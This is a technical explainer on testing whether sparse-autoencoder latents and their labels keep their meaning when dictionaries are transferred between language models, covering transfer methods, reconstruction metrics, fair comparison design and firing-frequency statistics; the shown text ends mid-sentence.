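# Checking that sparse dictionary latents keep their meaning after transfer to another model

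## What does it mean for a latent to keep its meaning in another model?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites a language model's internal state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. The SAE's dictionary consists of that set and the rule for when each direction is used. Researchers give the entries short labels, such as "legal terminology" or "last comma in a list", and use the labels to study, monitor or edit the model.

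Training and labelling a dictionary takes a lot of work, so people reuse dictionaries from one model (the source model) on another (the target model), which may be a chat version of the same network, a larger model of the same family, or something unrelated. The dictionary's numbers are easy to copy, but its labels may not fit the target model. Someone wrote them after looking at what each latent responded to in the source model, and nothing in the procedure guarantees that it responds to the same things in the target.

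### Latents and features

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a long list of numbers for each token at each layer. This list is the token's activation vector, and its length is the model's width. The SAEs discussed here mostly take their input from the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Sawant and Krejčí (2026) describe the residual stream as a shared memory in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*. Models seem to represent far more properties than there are numbers in the activation vector. The usual explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that each property is represented by a direction in activation space rather than by its own number, and that the activation on any given token is the sum of a few such directions, each in some amount. An SAE tries to recover the directions and their amounts.

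Written with activations as rows, the convention of Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, an SAE turns an activation $x$ into a reconstruction $\hat{x}$ in two steps, an encoder and a decoder:

$$f(x) = \sigma(xW_e + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = f(x)W_d + b_d.$$

Each unit of the dictionary, or latent, has one column of $W_e$ (its encoder vector), one entry of $b_e$ and one row of $W_d$ (its decoder vector). Multiplying the encoder vector with $x$ and adding the bias gives a score for how strongly the latent's pattern is present. The function $\sigma$ sets most scores to zero, and its output for each latent is the activation $f_i(x)$. A latent fires on a token when its activation is above zero. The decoder multiplies each firing latent's decoder vector by its activation and adds up the results. Training reduces the gap between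 $x$ and $\hat{x}$ while keeping the number of firing latents low.

SAEs differ in their choice of $\sigma$. With ReLU, a latent fires whenever its score is above zero. JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned, positive threshold and zeroes every score below it. TopK keeps the $k$ highest scores on each token and zeroes the rest. This choice affects which latents fire after a transfer. If the target's activations run on a larger scale, a JumpReLU latent can fire on tokens where it used to be zero. A TopK dictionary still fires at most $k$ latents per token, so a latent can stop firing just because other latents' scores rose.

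This report uses the word "latent" because earlier papers used "feature" both for the units of an SAE and for the properties that the model itself represents. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a large public release of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, reserves "latent" for the units and "feature" for the properties. A latent may not capture a feature even in the model it came from. After transfer, it may also fail to capture one because the target model lacks the feature or represents it somewhere the latent no longer picks it up.

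### Four ways to move a dictionary

If the two models have the same width, the simplest approach is direct reuse, which means running the source dictionary unchanged on the target's activations. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tried this on base models and their chat versions in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*. They replaced the chat model's middle-layer activations with the base dictionary's reconstructions and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next token. On Mistral-7B, prediction worsened by nearly the same amount as with a native dictionary (one trained from scratch on the chat model), although the base dictionary had more latents firing per token. The base dictionary failed on tokens with unusually large activations, which made up less than 1 percent of tokens and were mostly special tokens such as the marker that opens a text.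 Direct reuse did not work on Gemma v1 2B, whose base and chat weights differ unusually much. On Gemma 2 9B, Lieberum and colleagues later got a good result, similar to Mistral's, when they measured prediction, and a worse one when they measured reconstruction error.

Direct reuse leaves every vector, bias and threshold unchanged, so "the same latent" means the same detector. But the target model may not represent the same thing in the same direction. A chat model inherits most of its directions from its base model, whereas separately trained models do not share theirs, even at equal width. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), an SAE trained on one small transformer was run on others that differed in random seed, and it reconstructed their activations worse than a constant guess would. Rotating the other models' activations with a single orthogonal matrix brought explained variance (the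 share of variation that the reconstruction reproduces) back to within 0.025 of its value on the original model.

A stitch makes this kind of correction and also copes with models of different width. It is a learned affine map, a matrix plus an offset, between two activation spaces. Chen and colleagues train two at once, one up from a smaller model $A$ to a larger model $B$ and one down:

$$\mathcal{T}_{\uparrow}(h_A) = h_A P_{\uparrow} + b_{\uparrow}, \qquad \mathcal{T}_{\downarrow}(h_B) = h_B P_{\downarrow} + b_{\downarrow}.$$

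The training loss penalises each map for missing the other model's activation on the same token. It adds a second penalty when a round trip fails to end where it began. To use $A$'s dictionary on $B$, one could map $B$'s activation down, run the SAE there, and map the reconstruction back up. Because everything outside $\sigma$ is affine, the three steps collapse into a single new SAE. The encoder scores for an activation $h_B$ are

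$$(h_B P_{\downarrow} + b_{\downarrow})W_e + b_e = h_B(P_{\downarrow}W_e) + (b_{\downarrow}W_e + b_e),$$

and the same regrouping on the decoder side completes the set:

$$W_e' = P_{\downarrow}W_e, \quad b_e' = b_{\downarrow}W_e + b_e, \quad W_d' = W_dP_{\uparrow}, \quad b_d' = b_dP_{\uparrow} + b_{\uparrow}.$$

Every vector changes here, but latent $i$ in $B$ still does exactly what latent $i$ in $A$ would do with the translated activation. How well the latent keeps its meaning therefore depends on how good the translation is, and some loss is unavoidable because $A$ has fewer dimensions than $B$. The converted dictionary can read and write only a subspace of $B$ with at most as many dimensions as $A$, so its latents cannot detect anything $B$ represents outside that subspace. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the share of variance left unexplained rose from 0.17 to 0.52 between two Pythia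 models, from 0.11 to 0.39 between GPT-2 small and medium, and from 0.21 to 0.42 between Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Some kinds of latent also transferred much better than others.

*One Adapter Pair per Model* (Kim, Mun and Han, 2026) uses a related method in which each model gets one pair of adapters, into and out of a common space. All the models, including one added after the SAE was trained, share a single SAE with 32,768 latents.

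One can also discard the old vectors and keep only the numbered slots with their labels. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, learn one list of latents for four base models of about a billion parameters each, with a separate encoder and decoder for every model. They then freeze these and attach a new model by fitting a fresh encoder and decoder to it, using the latents that fire for the original models on each stretch of text as the reference. Latent 512 in the new model shares no vector with latent 512 in the old ones, but it counts as the same latent because training pushed it to fire on the same text. On Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, reconstruction matched that of a native dictionary. But the training objective already rewards agreement about which latents fire, so finding such agreement afterwards is weaker evidence of shared meaning than it would be under direct reuse.

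Continued training starts from a transferred dictionary and trains it further on the target model's activations. Kissane and colleagues did this with their Mistral-7B dictionary and needed 5 million tokens to rival the reconstruction of a native dictionary trained on 800 million. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) made all their SAEs for the chat versions of Gemma 3 this way, training on responses the chat models had generated.

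In this case, only the latents' numbering and starting point are certain to carry over. The loss has terms for reconstruction and sparsity, but none that keeps latent 512's meaning the same. Chen and colleagues found that decoder vectors rotate less during training from a stitched start than from a random one, but that is an average, and individual latents could still rotate far. McDougall and colleagues cite earlier results from their laboratory as showing that such fine-tuning preserves the latents' interpretability, but a latent can stay interpretable and come to mean something else. Kissane and colleagues list among their limitations that they did not evaluate how interpretable the fine-tuned latents were.

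### Three senses of meaning

Suppose a latent is labeled "contract law" in the source model. Saying that it keeps its meaning in the target model could mean that it fires on the same text, that "contract law" still describes the text it fires on, or that it has the same effect on the model's output when active.

Even within one model, what activates a latent can differ from what the latent does to the output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a latent that fires mainly on sentences about business and finance, but amplifying it makes the model produce words related to war. The two topics are related (trade wars, bidding wars), yet a label based only on the activating text or only on the output would leave one of them out. In the paper's experiments on four language models, descriptions based on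 activating text were better than descriptions based on output tokens at predicting what makes a unit fire, but worse at predicting its effect on the output. The differences were often large.

A latent's label may also fail to match the text the latent fires on. The label is a guess at a rule, made from a sample of passages, and it can be too broad from the start. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested this with Serbian, which is written in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet. Latents whose labels describe some semantic content missed that content up to four times as often in Serbian as in English. They also missed it more often in Cyrillic than in Latin script, although the two versions differ only by mechanical transliteration. If such a label fails on the target model, the transfer may not be the cause. A latent can also fire on a somewhat different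 set of passages in the target model and still fit its label.

In the one case where someone has measured both across several models, latents' effects on output carried over less reliably than their descriptions. Ognev and colleagues scored how well each label fits the latent's activations in each of their four models. A latent whose label scored well in one model tended to score well in the others, with correlations between 0.89 and 0.93. Faithfulness scores, which concern the effect on the model's output, correlated at only 0.37 to 0.46. Ognev and colleagues also used the input score from Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. This score counts how many of the tokens on which a latent fires most strongly are also among the tokens its decoder vector promotes most. Input scores correlated at 0.52 across models, and a companion score for the output side at 0.48. These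 latents were trained jointly, so a directly reused dictionary may not show the same pattern.

The usual checks after a transfer cover only the first two senses. Firing frequency, top-activating examples, and counts of dead latents (which never fire) and newly dense ones (which now fire on a large share of tokens) all concern the text that makes a latent fire. Automated explanations, in which one language model writes a description and another tries to predict activations from it, concern the description. A latent could pass all four checks and still affect the target model's output differently from how it affected the source model's. Anyone who plans to edit the target model with the latent also needs an intervention experiment.

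### Why good reconstruction does not settle the matter

Most published evidence that dictionaries transfer is about reconstruction, and the standard measure is explained variance:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \mathbb{E}[x]\|^2}.$$

It is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the mean. The formula contains the sum $\hat{x}$ but has no term for which latents contributed to it.

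A toy example shows what a transfer check can miss. A model with two-dimensional activations processes text in which 60 percent of tokens come from recipes and 40 percent from court rulings. In the source model, every recipe token has the activation (1, 0) and every ruling token has (0, 1). The dictionary has two ReLU latents. Latent 1, labelled "recipes", reads and writes the first coordinate with an encoder bias of −0.10, so it returns 0.90 when the true value is 1. Latent 2, labelled "court rulings", does the same for the second coordinate with a bias of −0.15, so it returns 0.85. The squared error is 0.01 on recipes and 0.0225 on rulings, which averages to 0.015 over all tokens, and the explained variance is 96.9 percent.

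Suppose the target model stores the two the other way round, with recipes at (0, 1) and rulings at (1, 0), and we run the dictionary on it unchanged. Latent 2 now reconstructs the recipes and latent 1 the rulings, so both labels are wrong. Yet the average error only rises from 0.015 to 0.0175 and explained variance falls to 96.4 percent, changes that could easily be mistaken for noise. Firing frequency is a clue here, because latent 1 drops from 60 to 40 percent of tokens. With an even mix of recipes and rulings, the frequencies would not change, and one would have to read the passages to notice the swap.

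A full exchange between a base model and its chat version is unlikely, and a stitch would undo it because the stitch learns from matched tokens. Partial exchanges do seem to occur. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) applied base dictionaries directly to the chat versions of six models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Unexplained variance rose by about 5 percent when the text changed from pretraining data to chats, and by another 2 to 3 percent when the model changed as well. The paper then compared which latents fired in the two models on the tokens where base and chat activations diverged most (a cosine similarity below 0.9, roughly 13 to 17 percent of tokens). The latents that fired in both models made up between 10 and 50 percent of those that fired in either. With 100 latents active per token, this means the two models shared between 18 and 67. The overlap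 on ordinary text should be higher, since these tokens were chosen for their divergence.

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) reports a similar gap without any such selection. Raw activations kept a cosine similarity above 0.96 to their values before fine-tuning, while the similarity for latent activations fell as low as 0.557 in a deep layer. Both results show that latent activations can change a lot while a summary of the raw activations barely changes. Neither proves that any label has become wrong, because a latent may fire on new tokens when the model uses an old feature in new places.

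Averages hide failures in two other ways. A latent that fires on one token in ten thousand can be entirely wrong and barely change the mean error. A few directions can also dominate the variance, which hides errors in the others. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a single direction carried 96.2 percent of the variance in the vision model DINOv2. SAEs on this model left only 1.3 percent of the total variance unexplained, but they failed to explain 34.3 percent of the variance outside that direction.

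Even on the model a dictionary was trained on, good reconstruction does not imply that the latents match real features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained four types of SAE on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. All four explained about 71 percent of the variance, but three recovered just 7 to 9 percent of the true features, almost exclusively the most frequent ones. The best, a TopK SAE, recovered 43 percent. Dictionaries with partly random components also do well on several standard scores. Reconstruction on the target model can therefore show that the dictionary as a whole does not fit, but it does not test whether the latents' labels still hold.

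### What a wrong label costs

Reusing a dictionary and its latent descriptions on another model saves a lot of work. Lieberum and colleagues released more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million latents. To describe a latent, researchers collect passages on which it fires and have a language model summarise them, and they must repeat this for a dictionary trained from scratch on a new model. The descriptions would be most useful for chat models, because those are the models people talk to. Google DeepMind (2025) presented part of the Gemma Scope 2 release as tools for analysing chatbot behaviour.

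If a latent's meaning changes in the target model, its old label can mislead anyone who relies on it. Someone monitoring the target for instructions to do harm, for example, might watch a latent that carried that label in the source model. If the latent has stopped responding to such instructions, the monitor reports nothing, just as it would if the target were behaving well. If the latent now responds to some harmless topic, the monitor raises false alarms, which at least get noticed. Someone who edits the target by suppressing a mislabelled latent changes some other behaviour and leaves the intended one in place. Even within a single model, Karne found no sign in the labels of where they fail. Ognev and colleagues admit that a shared dictionary could score well on every measure they report even if its labels failed to transfer.

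## How can the two models be compared fairly?

Most labels describe what a latent responded to when the source model read ordinary web text. Running the dictionary on a chat model, usually on conversations, changes both the model and the text. Suppose a latent labelled "apologies" fires on 1 token in 10,000 when the source model reads web pages, 30 in 10,000 when it reads conversations, and 36 in 10,000 when a chat model reads the same conversations. Nearly all of the rise from 1 to 36 comes from the text, because people apologise more in conversations than on web pages.

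### Separating the text from the model

A crossed design runs the dictionary under at least three conditions: the source model on pretraining text, the source model on chat text, and the target model on chat text. Let $U$ be the quantity of interest, such as unexplained variance or the firing frequency of one latent. With $S$ and $T$ for the source and target models and $p$ and $c$ for pretraining and chat text, the total change splits into two parts:

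$$U(T,c) - U(S,p) = \underbrace{U(S,c) - U(S,p)}_{\text{change of text}} + \underbrace{U(T,c) - U(S,c)}_{\text{change of model}}.$$

Galichin and colleagues used this design, with TopK dictionaries of 65,536 latents (100 active per token) at three depths in each of their six base models. About 5 points of the loss reported earlier came from the change of text and 2 to 3 from the change of model, so roughly two thirds of the loss was already present in the base models. The Qwen2.5 models were an exception and showed little loss in any condition. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of conversation in the training data of Qwen's base models.

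A fourth condition, the target model on pretraining text, is easy to add. It shows whether the target model loses the 2 to 3 points on all text or only on conversations. For a single latent, a difference only on conversations suggests that the target model uses it in a new way, whereas a difference on all text suggests that its direction has moved.

A native dictionary roughly indicates the best achievable score, but that comparison can also mix the effects of text and model. The native dictionaries in the same study left about 9 points less variance unexplained than the transferred ones, but they had the advantage of being trained on both the chat model and chat text. However, they were trained on only 0.5 billion tokens, against 2 billion for the base dictionaries, so the gap might be wider with equal training.

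For a fair comparison, both models have to read identical text, including the replies. If each model writes its own replies, the latents will differ simply because the replies do. The usual solution is to generate the replies once and feed the finished transcript to both models. It helps to record which model wrote the replies, since the transcript will be more typical of that model than of the other.

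### Chat templates

Chat models take input in a template whose marker tokens show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Base models have no such template. In a case study of refusals in Gemma 2 2B, Galichin and colleagues read the chat model at the last token of its template and the base model at a newline between the instruction and the response. This choice is reasonable because both positions come just before the answer. But the tokens and some of the text before them differ, so part of any difference between the models may come from the format.

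Comparing the chat model's runs on the same conversations with and without the template measures the effect of the template. Comparing the base model with the chat model run without the template measures the effect of changing the model. Plain text is unusual input for a chat model, so the run without the template doesn't represent normal use.

The next step is to compare only tokens that both inputs contain. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) applies a base model's dictionary to fine-tuned versions of the model at matching positions. It leaves out special tokens, early template positions, and positions where the same token recurs across many prompts. The template still has some influence, because later tokens attend to it.

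The excluded tokens may also matter. *Breaking the Block* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found that changing the activations of special tokens through an SAE can improve the text a chat model generates. A latent that fires mostly on such tokens can look dead in the main comparison, which skips them, so it needs a separate check. The paper also criticises training SAEs on unrelated texts joined end to end and cut into equal blocks, because tokens then attend to text from other conversations. Evaluating on such blocks has the same problem, and feeding in each conversation separately avoids it.

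### Models with different tokenizers

A base model and its chat version normally split text the same way, so the hundredth token of a document is the same token in both. Unrelated models split text differently, and one has to match their tokens before comparing latents. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, do this by moving through both token sequences together:

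1. Skip tokens without content, such as special tokens and white space.
2. Decode the current token of each model. If the two pieces of text are the same, pair the tokens and move on.
3. If they differ, add the next token to whichever side has the shorter text, and compare again.
4. Once both windows decode to the same text, pair the activations at the last token of each window, and continue from there.

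One model may encode "1989" as a single token while another splits it into "198" and "9". The procedure first compares "1989" with "198", which don't match, so it adds "9" to the second window, and the texts then match. It pairs the first model's activation on "1989" with the second model's activation on "9", because the second model has not processed the whole number until that token. The second model's activation on "198" is left unpaired, so the comparison excludes anything a latent does there.

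With Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, the method aligned 992 of 1,000 texts. Seven of the eight failures were conversations, and six involved special characters such as box-drawing symbols, arrows and curly quotation marks. A latent for such characters could therefore lose a larger share of its evidence than the overall failure rate of 0.8%.

Ognev and colleagues extended the procedure to four tokenizers at once. Their version ignores differences in case, spacing and Unicode form, and gives up on a window that grows beyond 16 tokens. Of 4 million windows, 93 percent needed only one token from each model, and the matched positions made up 91 to 93 percent of each model's tokens. Nine of about 11,500 chunks of text failed. Seven contained Khmer, Hebrew or Lao script, and the other two 17-digit identifiers. The corpus was English, so failures would probably be more common on multilingual text. Both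 versions of the procedure skip white space, so neither can test a latent for line breaks or indentation.

*CSD* (2026), a method for training one model on the predictions of another, aligns tokens by their character positions in the original text. It extends whichever token range ends earlier until both end at the same character, then checks that the decoded texts agree. When it can't match a range, it marks that range as invalid, whereas Ognev and colleagues drop the rest of the chunk. With any of these methods, firing frequencies should be calculated over only the matched positions, so that both models have the same denominator.

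### Tokens with very large activations

The 2024 tests of direct reuse described earlier ran both models on the same 50,000 to 100,000 tokens from the Pile, a pretraining corpus. Transfer worked for Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Mistral-7B and failed only for Gemma v1 2B. Even where it worked, it failed on tokens with outlier norms, whose activation vectors are far longer than usual. These tokens made up about 0.2 percent of the activations in most of the models.

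A very small share of tokens can dominate the average error because the error formula squares lengths. If 0.2 percent of tokens have activations 30 times as long as the rest, they carry 64 percent of the total squared length, and the reconstruction score mostly measures how well the dictionary reconstructs them. Putting a bad reconstruction back into the model also harms the processing of later tokens, which attend to the badly reconstructed ones.

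Fine-tuning can also change which tokens are outliers. In base Qwen 1.5 0.5B, every outlier was the marker that opens a text. The chat version had more than three times as many outliers, and 71 percent of them were other tokens among the first ten positions. Filtering each model by its own norms therefore leaves the two models with different sets of tokens. It is safer to drop a position from both models whenever it is an outlier in either.

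Researchers have not settled on a cutoff for outlier activations. Jiralerspong and Bricken ignore activations with norms more than twice the batch median during training, and report that some in Qwen3-8B reach ten times the median, especially at the first token. Ognev and colleagues looked for tokens with activation norms above eight times the median and found none at the layers they used. A lower cutoff removes more ordinary tokens along with the outliers, so the share of tokens removed should be reported with every result.

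### What later tests added

The 2024 tests also included a trial on about 50 instructions with answers from the chat version of Mistral-7B. Both the base and the native dictionary reconstructed this text worse than text from the Pile, but the gap between the two dictionaries stayed small. This early result suggested that reconstruction depends more on the text than on the model.

Later the same year, Gemma Scope reported a larger test on 1,024 responses generated by the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The base dictionaries preserved next-token prediction nearly as well as native ones but were worse at reconstruction. Gemma Scope suggests that fine-tuning mostly reweights old features and adds some chat-specific ones that have little effect on the next token. If so, a dictionary could score well on prediction while missing the features that make a chat model different. Prediction scores on the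 user's half of a conversation are even harder to interpret. Inserting the base dictionary sometimes improved them, presumably because chat training doesn't teach a model to predict what users write.

Later work has found that depth matters. *DLM-Scope* (2026) trained base and native dictionaries with identical settings and inserted both into the instruction-tuned version of Dream-7B, a diffusion language model that writes by filling in masked tokens over many steps. The dictionaries performed almost identically at layers 1, 5, 10, 14 and 23. At layer 27, the deepest tested, the base dictionary raised the model's loss much more than the native one when the model generated responses to instructions. The 2024 tests on Mistral and Qwen used only a middle layer, and Galichin and colleagues stopped at about three quarters of the depth, so their good results don't cover the last few layers.

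Some researchers treat transfer as established. In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) apply the Gemma Scope base dictionaries to all 42 layers of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and cite the 2024 results as justification. They report reconstruction scores for the dictionaries they trained on Llama and Qwen models, but none for Gemma. They also read only the last token of each prompt, whereas the main Gemma Scope result concerns the tokens of generated responses. The dictionaries may well transfer on those prompt tokens too, but checking this on their own prompts would have taken little work.

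### Reading the right layer

A comparison can go wrong if the activations come from the wrong place in the network. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) applied a dictionary trained on the base version of Qwen3-1.7B to the chat version. The dictionary's published settings specify the residual stream after block 27, the last of the model's 28 blocks (numbered from 0). An early check used saved activations from after block 23 and gave an explained variance of 0.82, compared with 0.50 after block 27.

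The mistake is easy to make. The software Kazei used returns 29 activation vectors for each token, one from before the first block and one for each block. But the last vector has already passed through the model's final normalisation step, so the raw output of block 27 isn't among them. Capturing that output requires a hook, which is code that copies activations while the model runs.

The wrong layer had the higher explained variance, so a high score is no evidence that the layer is right. Each block only adds to the residual stream, so activations a few blocks apart can be similar. A more reliable test is to run the dictionary on the source model first and check whether it reproduces its published scores.

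The figure of 0.50 doesn't show how much fine-tuning contributed to the loss. It comes from the last token of short factual questions, a narrow sample compared with the general text the dictionary was trained on, and Kazei gives no matching figure for the base model. A native dictionary would help, and *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a set for the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, including the 1.7B. Kazei calls the transfer marginal by reconstruction and relies on an intervention instead. Pushing the activation along one latent's decoder vector made the model open its answer with a typical refusal phrase on all 30 questions tested.

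Scaling can cause a similar error. Many SAEs are trained on activations divided by a constant $C$, which brings them to a standard length. Some releases, such as Gemma Scope, then fold $C$ into the SAE's parameters so that it can take raw activations. Dividing by $C$ again makes the input far too small, and most latents stop activating. This would look like a failed transfer, but it would also happen on the source model.

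### What to fix before measuring

Each of the following choices can turn a pass into a failure or the reverse, so they should be written down before anyone looks at the results.

- Corpus: one sample of pretraining text and one of conversations, both run through both models, with the template and the author of the replies on record.
- Token count: enough for the rarest latents under test. Ognev and colleagues sorted latents by which models used them on at least 0.1 percent of tokens. Of those that seemed specific to one model in a sample of 20,000 tokens, only 22 percent still did at 100,000.
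- Layer: the block number, and whether the activation comes before or after normalisation.
- Scaling: the source model's constant for both models under direct reuse. Rescaling the target's activations to the source's average length is a separate experiment, and in the Gemma Scope test it brought no benefit.
- Excluded tokens: one rule for both models, the share of tokens it removes, and a list of the latents that fire mainly on those tokens.
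- Pass criteria: a threshold for each check, and a minimum number of firings below which a latent counts as untested. Comparing two samples of the same corpus on the source model shows how much a latent's numbers vary by chance, and a threshold tighter than that would fail latents that haven't changed.

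## What does it show when a latent fires more, less, never or almost always?

The easiest check on a transferred dictionary is to run both models on the same text and count how often each latent fires in each model. One pass covers every latent, and nobody has to read any passages. The count usually reveals many latents whose frequency has changed. Finding out why is hard, because a latent's frequency can rise or fall severalfold while it still detects the same thing.

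### Measuring the change

Suppose a latent fires on $n_S$ of the matched tokens in the source model and on $n_T$ of them in the target. The log ratio of its firing frequencies is

$$r = \log_2 \frac{n_T}{n_S},$$

so $r = 1$ means that it fires twice as often in the target, and $r = -1$ half as often. A ratio works better than a difference because frequencies within one dictionary span several orders of magnitude. One extra firing per 1,000 tokens is a huge change for a latent that used to fire once in 10,000, and a trivial one for a latent that fires on every fifth token.

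The ratio comes from a finite sample, so it has a sampling error. Let $m_S$ be the number of tokens on which the latent fires only in the source model, and $m_T$ the number on which it fires only in the target. The standard error is approximately

$$\mathrm{SE}(r) \approx \frac{1}{\ln 2}\sqrt{\frac{m_S + m_T}{n_S\, n_T}}.$$

If a latent fires 30 times in the source and 45 times in the target, with 25 of those firings on the same tokens, then $r$ is 0.58 with a standard error of 0.20, about three standard errors from zero. If the models had been run on different texts, the standard error would be 0.34, and the same change could easily be due to chance. Even a change of three standard errors is weak evidence for a latent picked out of a large dictionary, because chance alone would put about 180 of 65,536 unchanged latents that far from zero.

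The formula also treats tokens as independent, which they are not. *Llama Scope* (2024), which trains dictionaries for every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, shuffles the training activations because those from one document are highly correlated. A latent for chess may fire 200 times in one article and nowhere else, which is closer to one observation than to 200. Resampling whole documents and recomputing $r$ each time gives a more realistic estimate of the error.

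### Small shifts, large changes

A latent fires when its pre-activation $z$, the encoder score before $\sigma$, exceeds a threshold $\theta$. Suppose $z$ is normally distributed over tokens with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. The firing frequency is then

$$p = P(z > \theta) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m - \theta}{s}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With the threshold 3 standard deviations above the mean, the latent fires on 0.135 percent of tokens. If the mean moves up by half a standard deviation, the frequency becomes 0.62 percent, which is 4.6 times as high. If it moves down by the same amount, the frequency falls to 0.023 percent, about a sixth of what it was. If it moves up by 3, the latent fires on half of all tokens. The encoder vector is the same in all four cases, and so is the order in which the latent ranks the tokens.

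An upward shift raises the firing rate proportionally more for rare latents. A shift of half a standard deviation doubles the rate of a latent that fires on 10 percent of tokens, but multiplies it by seven for a latent whose threshold is 4 standard deviations above the mean.

A transfer can cause such a shift without touching any feature. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, split the pre-activation of latent $i$, with encoder vector $w_i$, into a constant and a varying part:

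$$z_i = \underbrace{w_i \cdot \mu}_{\text{shift}} + \underbrace{w_i \cdot (x - \mu)}_{\text{signal}},$$

where $\mu$ is the model's mean activation and the biases are left out. If the mean changes from $\mu_S$ in the source model to $\mu_T$ in the target, the pre-activation moves by $w_i \cdot (\mu_T - \mu_S)$ on every token, regardless of content. Some latents move up, some move down, and those at right angles to the change stay put.

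A change of scale has a similar effect. Suppose the pre-activation has mean zero and the threshold is 3 standard deviations above the mean. If the activations become 20 percent longer, the threshold is only 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the firing frequency again rises to 0.62 percent.

The normal curve overstates how fragile the best latents are. A latent that detects something clear-cut may have two separate groups of pre-activations, a low one where the feature is absent and a high one where it is present, with the threshold in the gap. A small shift then barely changes when the latent fires. A histogram of pre-activations shows whether a latent has these two groups. It is worth saving the pre-activations along with the activations, which are zero everywhere below the threshold and so don't show the low group.

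Even in a single model, the set of active latents is an imperfect guide to meaning. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) changed the meaning of texts in controlled ways and found a mismatch between how much the meaning changed for people and how much the set of active latents changed.

### Dictionaries with a fixed number of active latents

In a TopK dictionary, latents compete for $k$ places on each token, so their frequencies always add up to $k$:

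$$\sum_i p_i = k.$$

In a TopK dictionary, a latent can fire less often simply because other latents fire more, since only $k$ latents can fire on each token. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) trained a TopK dictionary with 2.1 million latents and $k = 64$ on the base version of GPT-4o and applied it to post-trained versions. If ten latents of such a dictionary began to fire on every token after the transfer, they would take ten of the 64 places, and the other latents together would fire 16 percent less often even if the features they detect had not changed. The latents that used to make the top 64 only narrowly would lose the most.

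A log ratio from a TopK dictionary is therefore relative to all the other latents. Replacing TopK selection with a fixed threshold avoids this. *Llama Scope* trains with TopK and afterwards sets a threshold at which $k$ latents fire on average over the training text. Whether a latent fires then depends only on its own score. For a transfer test, one would set the threshold on the source model and keep it unchanged on the target, so that the total number of active latents can change, which is informative.

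### How many latents fire at once

Many papers report the mean number of active latents per token, which is the sum of all the firing frequencies. In *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, Kissane and colleagues measured it on text from the Pile, with outlier-norm tokens removed. Both models read the same kind of text, so the differences below come from the models.

| Model | Base dictionary on base model | Base dictionary on chat model | Native dictionary on chat model | Variance the base dictionary explains, base and chat |
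|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 95 | 126 | 101 | 68% and 61% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | 22 | 18 | 27 | 74% and 59% |
| Gemma v1 2B | 39 | 219 | 60 | 78% and −1,499% |

When the base model's dictionary was applied to the chat model on Gemma, the number of latents active per token rose more than fivefold and the reconstruction collapsed. The opposite direction was worse, with 6,928 of the chat dictionary's 32,768 latents firing on the average token of the base model. A jump this large is a reliable sign of poor transfer, but a dictionary can also transfer poorly without one. On Qwen the count fell slightly while explained variance dropped by 15 points, twice the loss on Mistral.

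Mistral's rise from 95 to 126 active latents per token could mean that every latent fires a third more often, which would suggest a general change of scale. It could also mean that 31 of some 131,000 latents started firing on every token while the rest stayed the same, which would suggest an offset that affects a few directions. Only the firing-rate ratios of individual latents can distinguish these cases.

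*Llama Scope* applied its base-model dictionaries to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 chat histories and found no significant rise in the number of active latents, except in the dictionaries for the last layer. For comparison, giving the base model documents of up to 8,192 tokens, eight times the training length, raised the count from 50 to 55.

The course project *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* measured how often individual latents fired when it ran base dictionaries on 256,000 tokens in two pairs of models. The log frequencies correlated at 0.94 between Mistral-7B and a version fine-tuned on mathematics, but at only 0.47 between first-generation Gemma 2B and a version fine-tuned on Python code. The Gemma model had been instruction-tuned before the Python fine-tuning, so it was two training steps away from its base. Its raw activations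 had also moved much further, with a mean cosine similarity to the base model's of 0.67, against 0.96 for Mistral.

The Mistral result is encouraging, but even with a correlation of 0.94 across the dictionary, hundreds of latents could have changed a lot. The correlation would also stay the same if every latent fired twice as often, because doubling adds the same constant to every log frequency.

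### Latents that never fire in the target

Many latents are dead before transfer. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that up to 90 percent of latents are dead in dictionaries trained without countermeasures, and 7 percent in its largest dictionary, which had 16 million latents and was trained with countermeasures. Dead latents have no reliable label, so the ones to investigate are those that fire in the source model but not in the target. There are four common reasons why this happens.

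The simplest is that the sample is too small. If a latent fires on a share $p$ of tokens, the probability of no firings in $N$ independent tokens is $(1-p)^N$. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for $p$ gives

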